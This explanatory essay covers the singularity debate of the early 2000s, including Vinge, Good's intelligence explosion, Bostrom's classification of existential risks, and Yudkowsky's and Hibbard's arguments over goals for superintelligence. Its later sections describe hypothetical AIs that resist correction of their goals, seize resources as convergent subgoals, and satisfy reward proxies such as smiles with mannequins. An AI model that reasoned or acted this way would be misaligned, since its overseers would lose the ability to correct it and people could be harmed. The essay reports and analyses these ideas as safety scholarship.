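# Extinction, subjugation and other catastrophic outcomes of superintelligence in the singularity debate of the early 2000s

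## The singularity debate and its main participants

In the years around 2000, when no computer could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, a small circle of computer scientists, inventors and philosophers argued about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. They called this event the singularity, and most of them expected it within a few decades. Their subject was superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Some thought the singularity would be the best thing ever to happen to humanity. Others, and sometimes the same people, described how it could end in extinction, in rule by machines or their owners, in war, or in a world that had lost everything people now value.

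### Vinge's singularity and Good's intelligence explosion

The term "singularity" in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that these would take over technological progress. He called this point the singularity, where "our old models must be discarded". John von Neumann had used the term in the 1950s for the general acceleration of technology, but Vinge reserved it for the arrival of superhuman minds. He saw four ways they might arrive: a computer "wakes up", a large network wakes up together with its users, people become so closely coupled to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists improve the human brain.

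The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. From that trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that the forecast had a weak basis. Most participants at a 1992 workshop, he reported, thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this last group was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the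 singularity might never come.

As of December 2026, four years of Vinge's window remain. AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, though no system yet surpasses the best people in practically every field.

Vinge's story relied on an older idea from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. The better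 machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called this the intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He believed human survival depended on building such a machine early. He said so in the opening sentence of his paper, which, as Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the passage nearly always leave out. Vinge accepted Good's account of the explosion, but wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that nobody could reliably confine a superintelligence.

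### Who took part, and where they argued

Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and drew people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. The economist Robin Hanson was among its more sceptical regulars. In 1998 he invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, including two who are important to what follows.

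The philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002 defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential, and he sorted such disasters into four classes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was still a teenager in 1998, announced that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, but he soon changed his mind. After talks at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He also started a mailing list, SL4, for the most radical ideas in the debate. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out how one might build a "Friendly AI", whose actions benefit humans and which stays that way as it improves itself.

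Two books published in 1999 reached people who had never heard of these lists. Hans Moravec, who had helped found the large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to succeed humanity and was fairly cheerful about it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, expected people to merge with their machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) recalled meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, and becoming alarmed. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could not easily attribute his worry to a dislike of computers. His essay, published in *Wired* magazine, proposed giving up some lines of research and did more than anything else to make the dangers a public subject.

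Kurzweil answered on his own website, KurzweilAI.net. Participants in the different venues read one another closely. When an outline of Kurzweil's next book appeared online in February 2001, Molloy (2001) pasted the text into a message to the Extropians list, *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it vanished from the web. Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains out of evolved neural circuits, stood somewhat apart from the rest. He expected people to go to war over whether work like his should continue.

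The main dates are these:

- **1993:** Vinge presents his essay in March at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsors.
- **1998:** Hanson collects the comments on it.
- **1999:** Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec publishes *Robot*.
- **2000:** Joy's essay appears in April, and the Singularity Institute opens in July.
- **2001:** Kurzweil posts his main essay on March 7, the date given in the 2004 reprint of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. *Creating Friendly AI* follows in June.
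- **2002:** Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks.
- **2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* and de Garis publishes *The Artilect War*.
- **2006:** The Singularity Institute holds its first annual summit.
- **2008:** Oxford University Press publishes *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and for which Yudkowsky wrote two chapters.

### Three ideas under one word

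These people often talked past each other because "singularity" had come to refer to three different claims. Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and observed that their modest versions support one another while their strong versions conflict.

The first is steady acceleration, and Kurzweil was its chief advocate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, so the rate of progress itself grows. He plotted computing speed per thousand dollars for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The growth had continued through five successive kinds of hardware, the latest being the integrated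 circuit. For technology as a whole, he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years adds up to nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress over a century. The estimate of the rate is much less certain, because progress in general, unlike computing speed, has no agreed unit.

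Kurzweil described the singularity as the period when the curve of technological progress looks vertical to an unaided human, although growth remains finite. He expected the new intelligence to remain part of human civilisation. If he was right, powerful technology would spread to many people over decades, and the dangers would include competition that people lose, owners who no longer need workers, and weapons within reach of small groups. Joy, reasoning from the same curve, expected that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day.

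Good's intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky also defended, follows a different pattern. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in a machine's intelligence makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. A small difference in *k* can determine whether the result is a useful tool or runaway improvement. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches ten and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the total reaches almost 1,300 fifty rounds after the first and keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

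Hanson argued in 1998, in effect, that *k* falls because engineers make the easiest improvements first. For decades computers had made chip designers more capable, yet chips had kept improving at the same pace because the design problems had grown harder too. This is good evidence about people with better tools, but weaker evidence about a machine that can rewrite the part of itself that does the designing, and nobody had such a machine to study in 2000. If *k* does stay above one, a single project could leave the rest of the world behind, and the outcome would then depend almost entirely on that machine's goals.

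Vinge himself used "singularity" in the third sense, as a limit to prediction. In the strong version, as Yudkowsky put it, nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, just as you can't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play chess as well as it does. Vinge argued that the gap between such a mind and ours would be deep. He distinguished a mind that is merely faster than ours from one that is better in kind, and asked whether running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years would ever produce a human insight.

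Taken strictly, this view gives no way to rule out any disaster or estimate its probability. Bostrom objected in 1998 that it would also leave people no reason to try to steer events, since no one could predict what any present choice would lead to. The chess example suggests a way around the problem. A weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with some confidence that it will win, because the player knows the program's goal. Most later arguments about catastrophe take this form, predicting where a given goal would lead without specifying much about a superintelligence's methods. Vinge himself did not hold the strict view consistently. He thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he named possible bad outcomes, including some he found scarier than extinction.

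### Hard and slow takeoff

The disagreement over acceleration and explosion became, in practice, a disagreement about speed. In a hard takeoff a machine goes from about human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks. A slow takeoff takes months or years, or on some accounts decades. Yudkowsky grouped each speed with other assumptions that tend to travel with it:

| | Slow takeoff | Hard takeoff |
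|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and needs human help | Rapid and self-directed |
| Place in the world | The AI works within the economy and must cooperate with people, whatever its goals | The AI has nanotechnology of its own and need not bargain |
| Mistakes | Someone can switch off the first version | The first version must contain no error that people cannot undo |

Yudkowsky recommended planning for the more demanding assumptions, including a hard takeoff. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is cautious if he halves the expected traffic, but the engineer designing the bridge is cautious if he assumes ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. This is a sound reason to design for a hard takeoff, but it is not evidence that one will happen. Yudkowsky's separate reasons for expecting one were that a machine could rewrite itself and add hardware, and that its transistors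 switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

### Nanotechnology, uploads and physical power

A mind running on a computer, however intelligent, would at first have no direct means of acting on the physical world. Writers of this period usually supposed that it would gain them through molecular nanotechnology, the anticipated ability to build machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. K. Eric Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, had popularised the idea in 1986 and published detailed designs in 1992. Yudkowsky drew on those designs for a one-kilogram computer performing 10²¹ operations a second, against his estimate of 10¹⁷ for a human brain, and for a manufacturing system that could copy itself in under an hour. At one doubling an hour, with enough energy and raw material, a single system would become about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two.

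In the assumed route from intelligence to power, a superintelligence works out how to build the first self-copying device, gets one made, and from then on needs no factories, workers or suppliers. Yudkowsky concluded that the first self-improving AI to pass human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Bostrom, too, thought in 1998 that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If it could not, he noted, the world might still change radically in a short time, but nothing would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days. All of these views rested on calculation, as no one had built a general-purpose machine of the kind Drexler described.

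Joy and Yudkowsky also saw nanotechnology as a danger in its own right. Joy grouped nanoscale machines with robots and engineered organisms because all three can self-replicate, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He feared that people could make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. Yudkowsky thought a few simple precautions would prevent accidents and worried more about deliberate military use. He concluded that people should try to develop AI first, and called nanotechnology the "deadline" for doing so.

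The same devices would make uploads possible. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain into a computer that runs the same processes. In the version named after Moravec, a microscopic robot enters the brain, studies one neuron until it can predict the neuron's output, takes over its function, and moves on to the next. Uploads were a second possible route to superintelligence, since a computer could run a copied mind faster or run many copies at once. By Yudkowsky's figures, the one-kilogram computer has the raw capacity of ten thousand brains. Uploads also made it harder to say whether posthumans, with capacities far beyond those of present people, would replace humanity or continue it, because they might remember having been born.

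Some of the feared outcomes don't require uploads or nanotechnology. Machines that outcompete people in an ordinary economy, or that people come to depend on, gain physical power because people give it to them.

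## How the bad outcomes were classified

A machine that kills everyone within a week and an economy in which people gradually become unnecessary are very different disasters, but people arguing about one often had the other in mind. Bostrom, then at Yale, tried to fit both into a single scheme and presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), classified the risks from superintelligence by outcome, alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids.

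### The grid and the definition

Bostrom described the size of any risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity alone give a grid of six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | You die in a car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
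| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal harm either kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they can no longer hope for the kind of life they aspire to. Examples are a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. The scheme therefore included subjugation from the start, putting the permanent enslavement of everyone in the same category as the death of everyone.

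Bostrom's classification depended more on whether the harm was permanent than on how cruel it was. He wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible", but he classed it as endurable because humanity could recover. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it destroyed but not existential.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part makes the category much wider than extinction, and the word "potential" causes most of the definition's problems.

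Bostrom also used the word "risk" broadly. An outcome's place on his list means only that nobody could yet rule it out. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know that it could not have.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his four classes from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. He defined the classes in terms of "posthumanity", meaning a society of the enhanced, longer-lived beings that humans might one day become.

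- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunch:** human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- **Shriek:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only as a tiny fraction of what could have been.

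The classification sorts futures by whether intelligent life survives, whether it then becomes posthuman, and, if it does, whether the posthuman world had little value from the beginning or lost most of its value later. The cause of the disaster is not a criterion, so one technology can appear in several classes.

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, because its goals could lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

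Three of the shrieks involve superhuman minds:

- **Take-over by a transcending upload:** one copied mind improves itself far beyond everyone else and may stop others from following. The posthuman world then reflects the preferences of a single egoist.
- **Flawed superintelligence:** a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out the wrong goals.
- **Repressive global regime:** an intolerant world government allows only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. A small group might form one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals.

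Bostrom explained his objection to the lone upload at the first Singularity Summit in 2006. Such a world might preserve one small element of humanity, he said, but "it should have been all of us rather than just one". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published the talk as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007).

The main whimper is an evolutionary one, in which uploads and machine minds copy themselves so fast that competition gradually eliminates whatever people value that gives no competitive advantage. Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agent at the top, might be able to prevent this, and he gave a friendly superintelligence as one example.

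He added two more cases in his endnotes. In one, a superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely. In the other, people fight a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability, a scenario popular with film-makers that he considered extremely improbable.

### Why one programming error appears twice

A superintelligence with the wrong goals is classified as both a bang and a shriek because the same mistake can end in different ways. If the goal gives the machine a use for the matter people are made of, and no reason to spare them, they die. If the goal refers to people but misdescribes what is good for them, they may survive in a world arranged around the mistake. Moore (2016), explaining the scheme on the Clearer Thinking website, wrote that a bang destroys humanity outright, while a shriek leaves it in misery under a computer's perpetual rule. This is a natural reading, but it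 is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which counts a posthuman world of great power and very little value as a shriek even if no one is miserable.

Taken literally, the definition of a bang also excludes an example that Bostrom clearly meant it to cover. A bang is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, but the machine that has converted the solar system is intelligent and comes from Earth. Intelligent life has therefore survived the death of every human being, and if the machine counts as a form of posthumanity, the result is a shriek. This mattered in the debate because Moravec and others regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Someone who agrees with them will not call the replacement of people by machines extinction without first asking what the machines are like.

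### Five futures sorted

Sorting some short invented futures shows how far the classes get.

| Future | Class |
|---|---|
| Engineers ask an AI for better batteries. It covers the planet with laboratories, and within a month nobody is alive. | Bang |
| A war destroys industry. The survivors' descendants farm for a million years and never rebuild it. | Crunch |
| The first upload makes itself superintelligent, prevents anyone else from uploading, and fills the galaxy with monuments to itself. | Shriek |
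| Uploaded people flourish for centuries. Then copies that have given up music, friendship and finally consciousness in order to work harder crowd out the rest. | Whimper |
| People live comfortably for ever as wards of a machine. It feeds, heals and entertains them, and lets nobody enhance their mind or build a rival machine. | Unclear |

The wards are still alive, so their future is not a bang. It is a crunch if only the people count, because human life goes on and never becomes posthuman. It looks different if the machine counts too, because a mind far beyond the human now runs the world. Bostrom discussed nearly the same case, a machine that holds humanity back, in an endnote. He thought the outcome would be a crunch only if the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, and would otherwise be a shriek. (The note says "whimper", presumably a mistake for "crunch",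 since it is attached to the list of crunches.) By that test, any machine that deserves the name superintelligence makes the wards' future a shriek. But Bostrom had defined posthumans as something people might become, and the wards do not become the machine.

Humans kept as wards of a superintelligence have not obviously suffered a disaster either. Someone who cares only that people live long and happy lives may see little wrong with the arrangement, but it lacks nearly everything that matters to someone who thinks people should govern themselves. The details also matter, because people who chose the arrangement and can end it by a vote are hardly wards.

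In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) classed this kind of future separately from extinction and irreversible collapse. In what they call permanent human disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of regaining it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous. They acknowledged that deciding which kinds of influence matter still takes a value judgement. But whether the people being looked after could change the arrangement is a more useful question than whether whatever looks after them is posthuman, and evidence could largely answer it.

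### Potential and desirability

Under the 2002 definitions, a world that never becomes posthuman has suffered an existential disaster even if nothing terrible ever happens in it. If ten billion healthy people lived in peace with roughly the technology of 2002 until the ageing sun made the Earth uninhabitable, in perhaps a billion years, that would count as a crunch. Bostrom accepted this implication and wrote that without technology there would be no chance of avoiding existential disaster, because failing to develop it is itself a crunch.

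That follows from his definitions and is not evidence about the world, but it affected the argument with Joy. A permanent ban on dangerous research that kept people from becoming posthuman would count as one of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Anyone who doubted that people should become posthuman had no reason to accept this.

Later critics raised the doubt more generally. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, objected that the dominant approach to existential risk measures disaster by the loss of enormous quantities of value, and that the utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions behind this measure do not represent most people's values. They thought this especially awkward for a field that claims to speak for humanity as a whole. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, also attacked the transhumanist premises, drawing on Adorno and Horkheimer's critique of the Enlightenment.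 These objections are strong against counting a peaceful plateau as a catastrophe, but much weaker against counting the bangs as catastrophes, because people can object to everyone dying without accepting transhumanism.

In his 2006 talk, Bostrom described "post-humanity" as just a label for the flourishing that civilisation might attain if everything went well. This definition makes it easier to see why losing posthumanity would be bad, but it fits poorly with the shrieks, in which civilisation reaches posthumanity and things still go badly.

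Bostrom admitted that we cannot tell which futures are shrieks unless we know what is desirable, and he left that question open. He argued that if a large part of what is desirable is that people now alive get to take part in the posthuman world, then even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a shriek. Without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread freezing of the dead, almost everyone now alive would miss it. On the same assumption, the 150,000 deaths that occurred every day were already part of a disaster in progress.

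He did think that some futures would be shrieks on most reasonable views. The self-absorbed upload is a good candidate. A small group that controls the first superintelligence is a weaker one, because he made that case depend on the group's values. The class is broad enough to include both a pleasant world that wastes most of its opportunities and, in the upload's case, a world that might be "worse than worthless", so readers can't tell much about how bad a future is from the label alone.

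### The 2013 revision

By the 2006 talk, Bostrom had added a "transgenerational" level to the grid, which made explicit that an existential risk had to affect the whole future of humanity. Ageing, for example, may kill everyone now alive, which makes it global and terminal, but it is not an existential risk because later generations could still cure it. Bostrom's 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity* then sorted futures in general into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

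In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) dropped the categories of bangs and whimpers. He also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
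| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Shriek, and any whimper that is unavoidable from the start |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later | Other whimpers, such as conquest by aliens |

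The classification was useful mainly because it separated facts from values. Bostrom pointed out that the first two classes are purely descriptive, while the last two require a value judgement. One can ask whether a civilisation is close to the limits of technology without deciding whether its members are posthuman, or whether that would be good. He also wrote that an existential catastrophe might not be bad overall, since it could prevent a worse one.

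A superintelligent civilisation counts as mature if it could quickly develop the relevant technologies, whether or not it uses them. If the wards' keeper is that capable, their world has not stagnated, and the remaining question is whether it is dismally flawed.

Bostrom's later classification made the gap in the bangs category easier to see, because it explicitly defined "humanity" as intelligent life from Earth, not the biological species. The "human extinction" class may therefore leave out the best-known way AI could make humans extinct, since a superintelligence that kills every person and goes on to master nature belongs, read literally, under "flawed realisation". His own examples support this reading, because he put a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds under flawed realisation.

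The revision did not answer the objection about peaceful plateaus either. A comfortable world that levels off below maturity still counts as a catastrophe, and Bostrom suggested that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be one too. He argued that people have reason to avoid an outcome if they are unsure whether it would be bad but sure that it would not be good. This argument does not help with the wards, whose lives many people would consider good.

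Writers on AI have since defined "existential risk" both broadly and narrowly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopted the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which includes stagnation and dystopia. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that writers switched between catastrophic, extreme and existential risk without defining them, and proposed that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction. The narrower meaning is much easier to apply, but it leaves no term for the wards or any other form of subjugation.

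### Joy's two categories

Joy had used a rougher division in 2000. He cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction and said that they left out many "horrid outcomes" short of it. He did not define the phrase, but his essay describes some outcomes that might fit. He worried that people who moved their minds into machines would no longer be human, and he quoted a long passage in which engineered people may be happy but have been reduced to the status of domestic animals.

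Joy's division does not require a theory of posthumanity. The peaceful plateau is not horrid, so it does not count as a disaster, while the wards' future probably is horrid, however content they are. But "horrid" does not specify how long an outcome lasts. It covers both a tyranny that falls after ten years and one that a superintelligence maintains forever, which Bostrom had designed his grid to distinguish.

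## Extinction by a superintelligence with the wrong goal

Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out one bang in more detail than any other. In this scenario, engineers who don't want anyone to die build a machine for a useful or harmless purpose, but make a mistake about what it will try to achieve. By the time they discover the mistake, the machine is too powerful to correct, and it kills everyone while pursuing its goal.

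### The chain of causes

The argument depends on the distinction between supergoals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. When a father drives to the chemist for his daughter's medicine, her health is a supergoal and the drive is a subgoal. If she recovered before he left, he would no longer have a reason to go.

In these terms, the chain has four steps:

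1. People give a machine a goal, by writing it down or by training.
2. The machine's supergoal differs from what they really wanted. They may have given it one of their own subgoals, or a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the real aim.
3. The machine becomes far more intelligent than people and gains physical power that they cannot take back.
4. It puts matter and energy to work for its goal, including the matter and energy that keep people alive.

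People die as a side effect, much as field mice die when a farmer ploughs. If the machine never gains power, it is only a defective product, and someone switches it off. Participants who expected a hard takeoff and molecular nanotechnology more or less took for granted that the machine would gain power. They argued mostly about how competent people could get the goal so wrong and whether a superintelligence would notice the mistake.

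### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, exterminating humanity in the process. He called this kind of error a "subgoal stomp", because a subgoal defeats the supergoal it should serve, and compared it to putting your shoes on before your socks. He wrote that it was one of the failures people most often asked him about.

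Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about this danger in 2001. If the AI's supergoal is to fulfil people's requests, and it destroys the solar system only because it did not look far enough ahead, it has defeated its own purpose, since nobody is left to receive the proof. He thought a simple check could prevent this: the AI could estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences when the number was large. He also argued that an AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that if such mistakes were a serious problem, many harmless ones would turn up in the laboratory first.

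If the programmers instead make solving the hypothesis the AI's only supergoal, converting the solar system is not a mistake by the AI's own standard. Yudkowsky wrote that such a design would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the programmers' part. A person who wants a proof also wants somebody to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. Programmers who give the AI only the wish for a proof leave out these other concerns.

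Yet Yudkowsky noticed that people who worried about controlling AI kept proposing milder versions of the same thing. They took something they wanted as a means and suggested making it the machine's absolute end, believing that an absolute goal has no loopholes. He thought instead that cutting a goal off from its reasons made it possible for a machine to satisfy the goal in a disastrous way.

Yudkowsky explained that an AI might use a whole solar system to produce a proof because some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they serve many different supergoals. A system is more likely to achieve almost any aim if it survives, improves itself and has more computing power. Converting everything might add only slightly to the AI's success, he wrote, but an AI whose goal gives no value to the world's current arrangement has no reason to forgo that gain.

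Suppose the machine has found a proof, its goal is to be as sure of the proof as possible, and each independent check halves the remaining doubt. After fifty checks the doubt is below one part in a quadrillion. The fifty-first check still reduces it, and more computers allow more checks. A machine with this single supergoal has nothing else to do, so it would keep checking long after a mathematician would have moved on to other things.

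Yudkowsky also named exceptions. A machine whose supergoal is to shut itself down will not try to survive. A machine whose goal cannot be undone once achieved has no reason to carry on afterward. He guessed that such a machine might then fall idle, keep pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". The argument from convergence therefore covers only goals that a machine can always serve a little better with more matter or computing power, though this is a large class. Yudkowsky did not think convergent subgoals were a fatal problem for Friendly AI, because a subgoal cannot override a supergoal that forbids it. He saw them as a reason to make sure that the first superintelligence had such a supergoal.

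### From mathematics to paperclips

In his 2002 list of existential risks, Bostrom used a similar example, in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem kills the person who posed it in the process. He described the error as mistakenly raising a subgoal "to the status of a supergoal". Yudkowsky had called this kind of error gibbering stupidity, but Bostrom presented it as a mistake that people might well make. He assumed that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to annihilate humankind.

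A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) changed the example to a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team has made a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

The paperclip example shows two things that the mathematical problem obscures. First, a machine can be intelligent without being wise about what to pursue. This is clearer with paperclips because nobody thinks they are worth dying for, whereas readers can easily imagine that a machine working on number theory has some higher purpose. Second, the goal can never be completed, because there could always be one more paperclip.

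Bostrom also explained why such a machine would not correct its own goal. A system with the top goal X judges every option by how far it promotes X, including the option of replacing X with Y. After that change it would work for Y and produce less X, so by its present standard the change is a bad idea. The paperclip maker would therefore resist reform even if it fully understood why people wanted to reform it. The same reasoning protects a good goal. Bostrom compared a machine with such a goal to a friend, who would not want to turn himself into someone who would hurt you.

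Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives that change from hour to hour, and they may have no top goal. Whether the argument applies to a given AI therefore depends on how people build it. Bostrom thought they should give it an explicit top goal because a friendly machine would then stay friendly, but that design also makes an error in the goal permanent.

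He thought people could reduce the risk by asking the superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request, or what they would want after long and careful thought, instead of spelling out everything themselves. This would help a great deal with clumsy wording, but only if the machine already had the goal of doing what people really mean. Otherwise, a superintelligence built to make paperclips could answer the question correctly and still go on making paperclips.

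### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's best-known example started from a goal that a scientist had proposed as a way to make AI safe. It therefore avoided an objection to the proof and paperclip examples, which was that no sane engineer would choose such a goal.

Bill Hibbard worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous, and he did not want to meet "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines unconditional love for all humans instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. This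 approach is based on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and comes to repeat whatever has brought it reward.

Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted something closer to a mother's love, which values each child and attends to whichever one needs help. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

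Yudkowsky attacked the proposal on the SL4 list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy such a machine. The machine would seem to work as long as it was unable to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky had described a stimulus and a reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that a baby starts by loving its mother for touch, warmth and milk, and that as its mind grows, these simple rewards connect to a rich understanding of who she is. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values based on what a machine can observe.

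That last remark is true, and Yudkowsky believed roughly the same thing. The two men disagreed about why babies turn out as they do. In an earlier exchange on the list, Yudkowsky had argued that human morality comes from particular evolutionary pressures that an AI does not share. He thought people might transfer the complexity of human morality to a machine, but reinforcement alone would not produce it. Hibbard answered that human ethics grows out of simple learned values and social life, and that machines that valued our happiness would develop their own ethics by living with us.

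### Technical and philosophical failure

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which smiling faces replaced the mannequins. Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two ways for well-meaning people to build a disastrous AI. In a philosophical failure, the machine does what its makers intended, but they intended the wrong thing. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its makers think it does, even if their intention was good.

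To illustrate philosophical failure, he asked readers to imagine programmers building communism, or any other favourite political system, into a superintelligence. The early communists were idealists who expected communism to improve workers' lives. They were wrong about the facts, but an AI with communism as its fixed goal could never act on that discovery, because its programmers would have given it a means when they wanted an end. This is the same mistake as the subgoal stomp, made here by intelligent and sincere people. By contrast, if Charles Babbage had somehow built a true AI before Copernicus, it could still have worked out that the Earth goes round the sun, provided Babbage had programmed it to weigh evidence rather than simply believe his astronomy.

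He illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army that he admitted might be apocryphal. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They had a hundred photographs of tanks among trees and a hundred of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It then sorted the other hundred photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon tried it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

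Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's machine could fail in the same way. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would behave as its makers hoped. Once it had nanotechnology, it could cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. If its hard-wired recogniser counted each picture as a smile, the smiles would far outweigh its makers' frowns.

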